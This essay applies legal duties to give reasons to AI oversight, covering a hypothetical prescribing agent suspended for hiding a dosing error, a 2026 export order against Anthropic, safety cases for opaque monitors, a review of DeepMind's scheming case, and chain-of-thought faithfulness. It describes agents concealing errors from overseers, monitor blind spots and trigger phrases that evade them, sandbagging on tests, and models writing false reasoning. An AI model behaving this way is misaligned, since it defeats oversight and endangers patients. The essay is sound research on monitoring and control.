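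The EU's top court adopted a similar rule in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). Britain had refused entry to a French and Algerian citizen who had lived there for 15 years and had a British wife and eight children. A tribunal ruled in public that he was a threat to security, but explained its reasons only in a closed judgment. The EU court held that he must always be told the essence of the grounds. It allowed more secrecy for the evidence, because disclosing it might endanger people or expose methods of investigation.

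Under *ZZ*, the authority must also prove that disclosure would harm state security, and judges may not presume that it would. If the judge finds that disclosure would be safe and the authority still refuses, the judge reviews the decision using only what the person has seen. The authority must therefore either disclose the material or stop relying on it. In an earlier case that the House of Lords quoted in *AF*, Baroness Hale observed that authorities facing this choice often find they can disclose more than they first thought.

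Companies have used the rule too. In 2010 a High Court judge held that it applied to an Iranian bank challenging Treasury restrictions, as vLex's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* records. The bank had to receive enough information to instruct its lawyers on the essential allegations, a standard the Treasury considered too generous. An AI developer could cite that ruling, but it would have to show that a suspension is serious enough, because Lord Phillips set the minimum for people facing consequences as severe as those of a control order and left open what milder measures require.

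### A gist for the prescribing agent

In the hospital case, before anyone has checked the hospital's software records, an adequate gist might read:

> Between 02:00 and 03:00 on 3 March, your agent ordered about twice the intended dose of a blood thinner for a patient. It corrected the order, but its summary for the supervising physician left out the first order. We believe the agent removed it. Your licence requires the agent to report every dosing error to that physician, even one it has corrected. We have suspended the agent because hidden errors of this kind could seriously injure patients. An automated monitor flagged the log, and an inspector has read it. You have until 17 March to respond.

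This leaves out the score, the threshold and the patterns the monitor looks for, but the developer can still answer nearly every sentence. It can produce the message that the agent sent the physician at 02:20, or argue that the licence doesn't cover orders a pharmacist stopped. "We believe the agent removed it" is the most useful sentence, because it prompts the developer to mention the hospital's nightly clean-up.

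If the regulator had only the score, it could write little more than that the log scored 0.97 and that high scores indicate concealment. Lord Bingham described a suspect in a similar position as facing a "bare, unsubstantiated assertion" that he could only deny. Strictly, the regulator would not be breaking the rule in *AF*, because it would have no secret evidence. But the usual remedy for secrecy, a closed hearing with a special advocate, would not help the developer. The judge and the advocate would see the same 0.97, because nobody has the reasons that a gist would summarise.

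An opaque monitor can still support an adequate gist if it points to something specific. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested flagged a model's denial that it had a particular hidden goal. A regulator could tell the developer which denial it believes was false, which conversation it came from, and what goal it believes the model has. That is about as specific as the allegation about the training camp. The developer could then search its training data for anything that might have taught the model that goal. It could respond without knowing how the probe works, though the court would still have to decide how much weight to give the probe.

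### What each audience needs

Parties other than the developer may also ask for reasons. Each party has a different job, so one may need information that the regulator can safely withhold from another.

| Audience | Its job | The least it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Answer the allegation | The gist, the rule, and a way to respond | The monitor's workings and the regulator's sources |
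| Court sitting in private | Decide whether the decision and the secrecy are lawful | Everything the regulator relied on, and someone to argue for the absent party | Material that played no part in the decision |
| Independent auditor | Find out how often the monitor is wrong, and about whom | The version in use, logs with known answers, and a description of the training data | The identities of patients and developers |
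| Regulator buying a monitor | Choose it and answer for its use | Error rates by type of case, known limits, notice of changes, and the right to send in an auditor | The code and weights, if an auditor has examined them |
| Public | Judge whether officials are using their power acceptably | The rules, whom they cover, their legal basis, and how many decisions officials made and reversed | Test questions and most details of individual cases |

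A court usually needs the fullest disclosure, but it sees only the cases that people bring. If nobody challenges a clearance, no judge will learn that the monitor missed something. An auditor can look at every kind of case and can report error rates to the public without revealing the test. Auditors are therefore particularly important where the regulator has good reason for secrecy, just as external reviewers are important for a safety case.

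### What auditors can find out

An auditor with *query access* can submit logs to the monitor and read the scores. This is enough to measure the monitor's error rates on logs where the truth is known, compare night agents with day agents, and test whether restoring a deleted order changes a score. If the monitor flags none of 300 randomly chosen honest logs, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, because a monitor with a rate of exactly 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,000 honest logs, again with none flagged.

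An auditor with query access can also check the vendor by rescoring a thousand old logs and comparing the results with the scores on file. If many differ, the vendor may have supplied a different version for the audit than the one the regulator used.

These results apply only to logs like the ones in the sample. If the vendor had trained the monitor to give a low score to any log containing a certain phrase, an auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably never discover this behavior. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need access to the model's internals, including its weights and activations, and to information about how developers built and tested it, such as code, training data and internal evaluation results.

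An auditor who has the monitor's weights can calculate which small changes to a log would lower its score fastest, instead of trying changes at random. This makes her much more likely to find a log that hides an error and still passes. She can also look for signs that the monitor is responding to something that accompanies concealment rather than to concealment itself. But if the vendor trained the monitor on logs that physicians had complained about, she will learn this sooner from the training records than from the weights. A neural network would remain opaque to her even if she had both the weights and the training records.

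Auditing a probe requires more access from the start, because someone has to run each test conversation through the model that the probe monitors. To do this herself, the auditor would need access to the developer's model, which would put the developer's trade secrets at risk as well as the vendor's. Casper and colleagues discuss physical, technical and legal safeguards for such audits. For example, the auditor could work on the developer's premises and take away only her results.

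### The order against Anthropic

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic tests this scheme on an AI developer. Officials kept most of their reasons from the public, although the decision did not, as far as anyone has reported, come from an opaque monitor. The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and its ban on unlicensed foreign users covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for Americans too because it could not easily tell them apart from foreign users.

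Two news agencies saw the letter and described its reasons differently. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that officials feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both can be right if Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts showing that these models created it, which would be a general assertion under *AF*.

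Anthropic seems to have received something close to a gist of the government's reasons, though apparently not in the letter. It said the government had told it of a way to bypass a safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied publicly that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials had a sound reason to keep the method secret, but Anthropic described the concern in a blog post without giving the method away, so the government could probably have done the same.

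Congress learned less than Anthropic did. Six days after the order, members of the House were still relying on public accounts and outside experts to understand its legal basis, according to their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

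That centre might have served as the auditor, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials had also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

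Anthropic had limited routes of appeal. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The department's regulations allow a written appeal against administrative actions to the under secretary who heads the bureau, but that was Kessler. Anthropic could still have sued on constitutional grounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about wind farms near a US Navy site, a federal appeals court held that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind an order depriving it of property. Anthropic could also have argued that the department had exceeded its powers, because export rules do not normally cover remote access to software, according to experts who spoke to Reuters.

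Instead, the company negotiated. Its engineers met officials almost every day, Lutnick held regular calls with the company, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, although National Law Review reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. A lawsuit might have taken much longer, but negotiation works best for companies with access to ministers, and it produces no ruling that the next developer can cite.

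### A testing framework that few companies have seen

The administration has since kept its general rules secret as well. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. A classified process sets the threshold for covered models, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August the White House briefed selected companies on the finished framework but decided not to publish it.

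The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for official approval before releasing the model widely in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict models if they don't follow the framework. If the framework is mandatory in practice, a developer that fails the tests faces much the same burden as the suspended prescribing agent's developer.

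The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records of the framework's legal authority. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records total 60 pages, seven of which are the framework itself. The office cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

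Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could train models to pass published test questions, and attackers might learn from the questions what to try. But Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could protect dangerous details with specific restrictions and still publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. The White House's case for secrecy also goes beyond danger. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* quotes a spokesperson as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

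Legal authority is the hardest thing to justify withholding. The only record the government identified on that subject is a draft executive order from May, which it says includes discussion with its lawyers. Officials can say which statute gives them a power without releasing their lawyers' advice, which governments have good reason to keep private so that it stays frank. Nobody can evade a test by knowing which statute authorises it.

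Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to decide, because officials say they derived it from AI companies' confidential customer lists. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. An independent auditor could check for that without publishing the list. Senators proposed a similar division between public and confidential information in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office. They asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

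Companies outside the process have the most immediate problem. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and who may see it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry fear companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Such a company can't tell whether its next model is covered or what standard the model would have to meet. If officials restrict the model, the company may first learn of the standard from a letter like Lutnick's.

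## Safety cases: whether an opaque monitor can serve as evidence

Once a developer knows what standard its system must meet, it still has to show that the system meets it. Suppose the developer in the hospital case retrains its suspended agent and asks the regulator to let the agent prescribe again. The developer proposes to run the score-only monitor alongside the agent and have a physician check every action the monitor flags. The regulator has until now used the monitor's score as evidence against an agent, but the developer wants to use the monitor's reliability as evidence in the agent's favour. Nobody can say how the monitor reaches its scores.

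This sort of argument is usually presented as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and that the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies.

### How a safety case fits together

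A *claim* states that something has a property, for example that a train is safe. *Evidence* is a test result or record that establishes a relevant fact, and an *argument* explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also defines *side claims*, which state what an argument assumes, and *defeaters*, which are doubts or objections that challenge a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

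Assurance 2.0 uses these terms. It is a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want every safety case to explain in ordinary language why the system has the property claimed for it. The reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims are. The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so to guard against confirmation bias they must look for defeaters and record how they answered each one, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

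A small case for the monitor might look like this:

| Part | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of the agent's dangerous actions |
| Evidence | Testers staged 59 dangerous actions, and the monitor flagged all of them |
| Argument | A monitor that missed 5 per cent or more would be unlikely to flag all 59 |
| Side claim | The staged actions resemble those the agent would take at the hospital |
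| Defeater | The agent may hide errors in ways that nobody staged |

Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports it. In a safety case for the monitor, leaving out the argument would also hide the side claim, which is the part most likely to be false.

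Safety case writers can answer a defeater, a reason to doubt the case, with new evidence or by showing that it doesn't apply. If a defeater contradicts a claim outright, they can add and support a claim that denies the defeater, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a case which claims that incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, and a defeater that challenges the evidence for this claim. Under Assurance 2.0, the writers must defeat that doubt, reduce it, or record it as a *residual doubt*, a remaining risk that somebody has to assess and accept. The method doesn't set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so two regulators could both follow it correctly and disagree about the same monitor.

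### What 59 successful trials show

Testers can estimate an upper limit on the monitor's miss rate the same way an auditor does for its false-alarm rate. A monitor that missed 5 per cent or more of dangerous actions would have less than a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 in a row. Catching all 59 in a test therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the monitor misses less than 5 per cent. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true.

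For any limit p, the number of trials n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed limit on misses | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the monitor misses one action, the testers need 93 trials instead of 59 to support the 5 per cent limit. If the vendor then retrains the monitor to catch that action, the testers have a new monitor and must start again. They must also report false alarms at the same threshold, because a monitor that flagged everything would pass all 59 trials.

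None of this requires anyone to understand the monitor, but the formula treats each trial as an independent draw from the dangerous actions the monitor will face at the hospital. If the testers wrote six scenarios and reworded each about ten times, they may have little more than six independent trials. Six successes show only that the miss rate is below about 39 per cent.

The mix of actions can also change. Suppose the monitor catches every deleted order but misses every error buried in a footnote, and footnotes account for 2 per cent of dangerous actions when the testers draw their sample. There is about a 30 per cent chance that none of the 59 trials will involve a footnote, in which case the monitor will pass them all. If the retrained agent later uses footnotes for 20 per cent of its dangerous actions, the monitor will miss that 20 per cent.

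### Whether more tests would help

Extra tests help only if they come from the conditions in which the monitor will work. Another 2,936 deleted orders would bring the total to 2,995 but provide no evidence about footnotes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for tests drawn from a system's operational profile, the mix of situations it meets in use. For a prescribing agent, testers could use hospital records to estimate how often each drug and type of patient occurs. But they have no comparable record of how a future agent will conceal its errors, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised a test.

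The regulator could ask several teams to invent ways of hiding an error, without telling them what the monitor looks for. It could also run the monitor at the hospital for three months while physicians check a random sample of the logs it passes. These tests would make the side claim more plausible, but they wouldn't show that the teams and physicians had thought of everything the agent might do.

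### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

A short program might compare the orders an agent placed with the orders in its summary and raise an alarm if any are missing. Someone who reads the code can see that the choice of drug makes no difference to the program, so successful trials with ten drugs are good evidence about an eleventh. She can also see that the program would never catch an order that appears in the summary with the wrong dose. With an opaque monitor, she would have to test the eleventh drug and the wrong dose to learn how it handles them.

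Understanding how a monitor works can also reduce the number of trials needed, a point Bloomfield and Rushby make about assurance in general. For example, suppose an engineer first thinks a monitor is equally likely to miss no dangerous actions or to miss 5 per cent of them. She needs 58 successful trials to become 95 per cent sure that it misses none. If reading the program had already made her 90 per cent sure, she would need only 15. This saving depends on her having read the program correctly, and running fewer trials makes her less likely to discover a misreading.

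People can also inspect evidence of how a monitor was built, even if they can't follow how it works. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced risks throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. They criticise AI developers for writing safety cases that focus on how a finished model performs in tests. If the vendor's records showed that it had trained the monitor on logs from forty hospitals, with many kinds of concealment, the regulator would have some reason to expect good results at another hospital. If the records showed that the vendor had used physicians' complaints as labels, the regulator would have a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the safety case.

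### Why two monitors may fail together

The developer might instead add a second monitor. If each misses 5 per cent of dangerous actions, the pair will usually miss more than the 0.25 per cent found by multiplying the two rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some situations are harder than others, so if one system fails, the situation was probably a hard one, and the other system is more likely to fail too.

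For instance, suppose one dangerous action in ten is hard to detect. Each monitor catches all the easy ones and misses half of the hard ones, so each misses 5 per cent overall. Even if their misses among the hard actions are unrelated, both will miss a quarter of those actions, which is 2.5 per cent of the total. That is ten times the 0.25 per cent the developer got by multiplying. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that, for two components, the difference between these two figures equals the covariance of the components' failures, a measure of how far they tend to fail together.

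A second monitor that cuts the miss rate from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent is still useful. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes and language models make different kinds of errors, which suggests that a mixed pair would do better than two similar monitors. But testers would have to measure how often both monitors miss the same action, because they cannot work this out from the monitors' separate error rates.

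Multiplication is valid in a special case that Littlewood and Rushby studied because of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The other is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might reasonably claim it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

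For the hospital, the opaque monitor would be the complex system and the program that compares orders would be the simple one. Suppose the monitor misses 5 per cent of deleted orders and there is a 10 per cent chance that the program has a fault. If the program is perfect, the pair misses nothing. If it has a fault, at worst it fails whenever the monitor does, and the pair misses 5 per cent. The chance of missing a deleted order is therefore at most 0.1 × 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent.

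The 10 per cent figure is a judgement, and people who misunderstand how an agent might hide an order could overrate both systems at once. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this remaining dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two systems. The limit also covers only deleted orders, because the program doesn't look for anything else. Since either system can raise an alarm, there will be more false alarms. For example, if the hospital's nightly clean-up removes orders from summaries, the program will flag every one.

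### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company said that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness to get past ordinary oversight. Situational awareness is roughly the ability to understand its own circumstances and use that knowledge. Gemini's test results suggested that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

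Six outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to this case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with the company. Each first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then checked its logic, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim, and wrote counter-cases against the main assumptions. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of the people who wrote the case.

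One of the reviewers' main objections was that severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Nobody had hidden the update, which was an ordinary change that had passed through ordinary controls. The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error, but that loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example alone casts doubt on the company's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

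The reviewers also found that the tests supported less than the company had concluded. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly at these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. The reviewers counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine all checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

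Another objection was that the model might be *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that knew it was being tested might leave the configuration file alone, just as a model that hadn't noticed the file mattered would. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out, and it used no methods for examining the model's internal states. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the formula used for the monitor, showing this would take about three billion trials without a failure.

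The reviewers did not have a description of the complete system, including the tools the model could use, or details of who would oversee it and how. "Internal deployment" could have meant use in a research laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The company had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. They also had no analysis of how much confidence the decision required, and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to approve Gemini or published it only as research.

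If the safety case was only research, the review was harsh, because it applied the standards for a deployment decision. The review is also not an independent test of Assurance 2.0, because Bloomfield helped create the method and co-wrote the review. But the faults it found are specific, and other people can check them against the published case. The reviewers found most of them without looking inside Gemini, because the company had set out its argument clearly enough to criticise. However, reading the argument more closely would not show whether sandbagging had happened.

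### What the person who decides must understand

A safety case used to be good evidence that somebody understood the system, because it was hard to write one otherwise. AI can now produce a coherent safety case that no person has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that decision-makers show that they understand what they are approving.

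They list four things, or "objects of understanding", that a decision-maker has to grasp:

| Object | What it covers | For the official deciding about the prescribing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | The claims, arguments and evidence | Why 59 trials support a limit of 5 per cent |
| System in context | The system and its surroundings | What the agent can order, and who checks its work |
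| Decision in frame | What the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong | Which patients an undetected error could injure |
| Frame selection | Why this is the right decision to be making | Why the choice is full reinstatement and not, say, refills only |

The official would record her grasp of these in a *personal understanding statement*. This is a small safety case whose top claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. To support that claim, she must show that she can explain the case, reason through it, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it and revise it. One proposed test is to plant errors in an analysis and see whether she finds them. In another, an expert changes something, such as halving the number of human overseers, and asks her which claims weaken.

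Nobody could master every detail of a large case, so Barrett and colleagues allow *warranted deference*. The official may rely on a statistician's work she could not reproduce, provided she understands its role in the case and can say why she trusts the statistician. This makes clear which parts she understands and which she takes on trust. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of deference, in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

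The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, she says how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on understanding it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, she records the gap and continues. Otherwise, she must close the gap, justify relying on somebody else, or not decide.

The team tried this out on an invented company, RobotCorp, that wanted to use a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. In one register entry, a team member understood only the role of Gemini's internal architecture but judged that this didn't matter, because only the model's results did. Another member understood only the role of the controls meant to catch bad code, and recorded that this gap did matter to the decision.

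It was reasonable to treat ignorance of Gemini's architecture as harmless because the team's redesigned safety case relied mainly on checks of the code the agent produced and physical safeguards on the robots, which would work the same way whatever was happening inside Gemini. In the prescribing case, the regulator could likewise ignore the agent's internal workings if it had a good enough monitor. It could not ignore the monitor's workings as easily, because the monitor is the control. Not knowing how the monitor works would be harmless only if other evidence showed that the trials resembled conditions in the hospital.

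RobotCorp's managers never decided to deploy the agent. The exercise exposed so many problems that the team changed the question to whether the company should invest in better controls. This is some evidence that the method makes people think, but the case was fictional, much of its evidence did not exist, and the method's creator supported the team. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried their tests on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether passing them shows understanding or only good preparation.

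### What looking inside a model could add

Sandbagging seems to call for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of many safety-critical uses because developers cannot fully set limits on its behaviour. They can learn that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, exists only by finding one that works. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Like the knowledge the comparison program provides, this knowledge would apply to cases nobody had tested.

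A deceptive model can also learn to tell its overseers what they want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Developers work hard to train models to sound helpful and friendly, so a model's internal states may reveal more than its answers do.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. Researchers' best tools introduce errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. Proving that a model is not deceptive is even harder, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether she would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to rule it out.

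One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that somebody who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts that researchers had studied. A further comment raised a problem for regulators in particular. Researchers who found a deceptive model by looking inside it might struggle to convince anyone else without an example of bad behaviour.

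Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either. He doubts that any current approach will give high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people, barring breakthroughs by AI systems that do research, but he expects earlier systems to be easier to check. A prescribing agent is a much easier target than a superintelligence, so interpretability could still be useful for the agent's safety case. But his argument does show that failing to find a problem inside a system is weak evidence that there is none.

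He recommends using a range of imperfect methods, including interpretability, because interpretability's mistakes may differ from those of other tests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective. Because a probe usually gives only a score, a developer could add evidence from inside the model to its safety case without giving the regulator an explanation it could read.

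This research can also help test whether trials resemble real use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used *steering*, altering a model's activations while it runs, and a simple version worked better than more complex methods. In the hospital case, testers could try to suppress the agent's recognition of a test and then repeat the 59 trials. If the agent began hiding errors in new ways and the monitor missed them, the original trials had not been representative. If nothing changed, the side claim would be somewhat stronger, though the steering might have failed without anyone noticing. Either way, the regulator would learn about the trials without having to understand the whole network.

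### When the argument is enough

An opaque monitor can sometimes serve as evidence in a sound safety case, but people must be able to inspect the argument built on it. Computational reliabilists are right that people can establish reliability without examining a system's inner workings, and in a safety case they must write down how they did so and what would prove them wrong. The developer could defend the 5 per cent claim with varied trials, the vendor's training records, and checks on logs that the monitor had cleared. The regulator could follow and challenge that defence without understanding how the monitor reaches its decisions.

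The claim must also be modest enough for that evidence to support it. If the hospital needed to miss no more than one dangerous order in a million, it would not be practical to show by testing that an opaque monitor met that standard, and interpretability couldn't supply the missing evidence. The developer would have to change the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for trying to assure the safe use of AI within a larger system rather than the safety of the AI itself. The hospital's pharmacy software could refuse any order above a fixed maximum dose, whatever the agent or the monitor did. Engineers could read that rule, test it thoroughly and make a strong claim about it. The opaque monitor would then be an extra protection, and the safety case would not depend on it to prevent overdoses.

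Simple safeguards like this are not always available. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that a self-driving car needs an accurate picture of the road and gets it from machine learning, whose accuracy they think nobody can assure. Checking a maximum dose requires only the order and the patient's record, but it would not catch an agent that gives a safe amount of the wrong drug and omits the mistake from its summary. If only an opaque monitor could catch that, the developer would have to record the monitor's unknown weaknesses as a residual doubt. The official who reinstated the agent would be accepting that risk on behalf of patients, and she could not enter it in her register as ignorance that doesn't matter.

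## Whether stated reasons are true and what they do to the people who read them

The official might be more willing to reinstate the agent under the citing monitor, which names log entries and a rule whenever it gives a high score. But the entries it cites may have had no effect on the score, and people who read a convincing explanation may stop looking for mistakes. A duty to give reasons is less useful if either happens often.

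### How a program explains a score afterwards

The program that produces an after-the-fact explanation usually has no access to the monitor's internals. It changes parts of the input, records how the score changes, and condenses the results into a short, readable summary. LIME fits a simple model to the monitor's scores for slightly altered inputs. SHAP, another common tool, takes the difference between the original input's score and the average score of a comparison group, and divides it among the input's features.

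Whoever runs such a program has choices to make. Suppose the monitor were a simple formula that started at 0.10, added 0.40 if an order was missing from the summary, and added 0.47 if the agent worked at night. The suspended agent's log would score 0.97. For a formula like this, SHAP gives feature k the share

φₖ = wₖ(xₖ − x̄ₖ)

where wₖ is the feature's weight, xₖ is its value in this log and x̄ₖ is its average value in the comparison group. Suppose 2 per cent of logs in every group have a missing order, and 30 per cent of all logs come from night work.

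| Comparison group | Share for the missing order | Share for night work |
|---|---|---|
| All logs | 0.392 | 0.329 |
| Day logs | 0.392 | 0.470 |
| Night logs | 0.392 | 0 |

Every row is correct, but a regulator that compared the agent with other night agents could truthfully report that the missing order accounted for the whole gap. The developer would then never learn that night work had added 0.47.

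Explanations of a real monitor's outputs can also be unstable. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that two almost identical inputs can get the same output but very different explanations. He argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system built, not the model itself. That claim is too strong for the formula above, where SHAP's sums are exact, but even there the developer would be arguing about a comparison group that somebody else had picked.

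### When the explainer has a stake in the outcome

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) considers what happens when the explainer and the reader want different things, as a bank and a rejected applicant do. An engineer who wants to repair her own model, by contrast, has no motive to pick a flattering comparison group.

They argue that an algorithm has only a coarse and incomplete picture of the world, which limits what any explanation can mention. Even within that picture, no single explanation is the true one. A company can therefore keep its model accurate and choose, from the explanations that fit, ones that nobody can contest. It doesn't have to design the model to fool a particular explanation tool.

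The regulator in the hospital case has a stake because it has publicly suspended a product, and the vendor has one because it wants to keep selling the monitor. American courts guard against a similar temptation by refusing to let an agency defend an order on grounds it thought of later. For explanation tools, the regulator could fix the method and the comparison group before any case arose, or publish the results for several groups. Either step would stop an interested party from choosing after seeing the answers, though neither would make one explanation uniquely right.

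### Reasons that a model writes itself

A monitor that is a language model can write its own reasons. Many models now produce a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning written out before the answer. Because it comes first, it looks more like a record of how the model reached the answer than an explanation made up afterwards.

In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning is a true record of how it reached its answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). They put hints in test questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for giving wrong answers that the hints pointed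 to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention using the hints.

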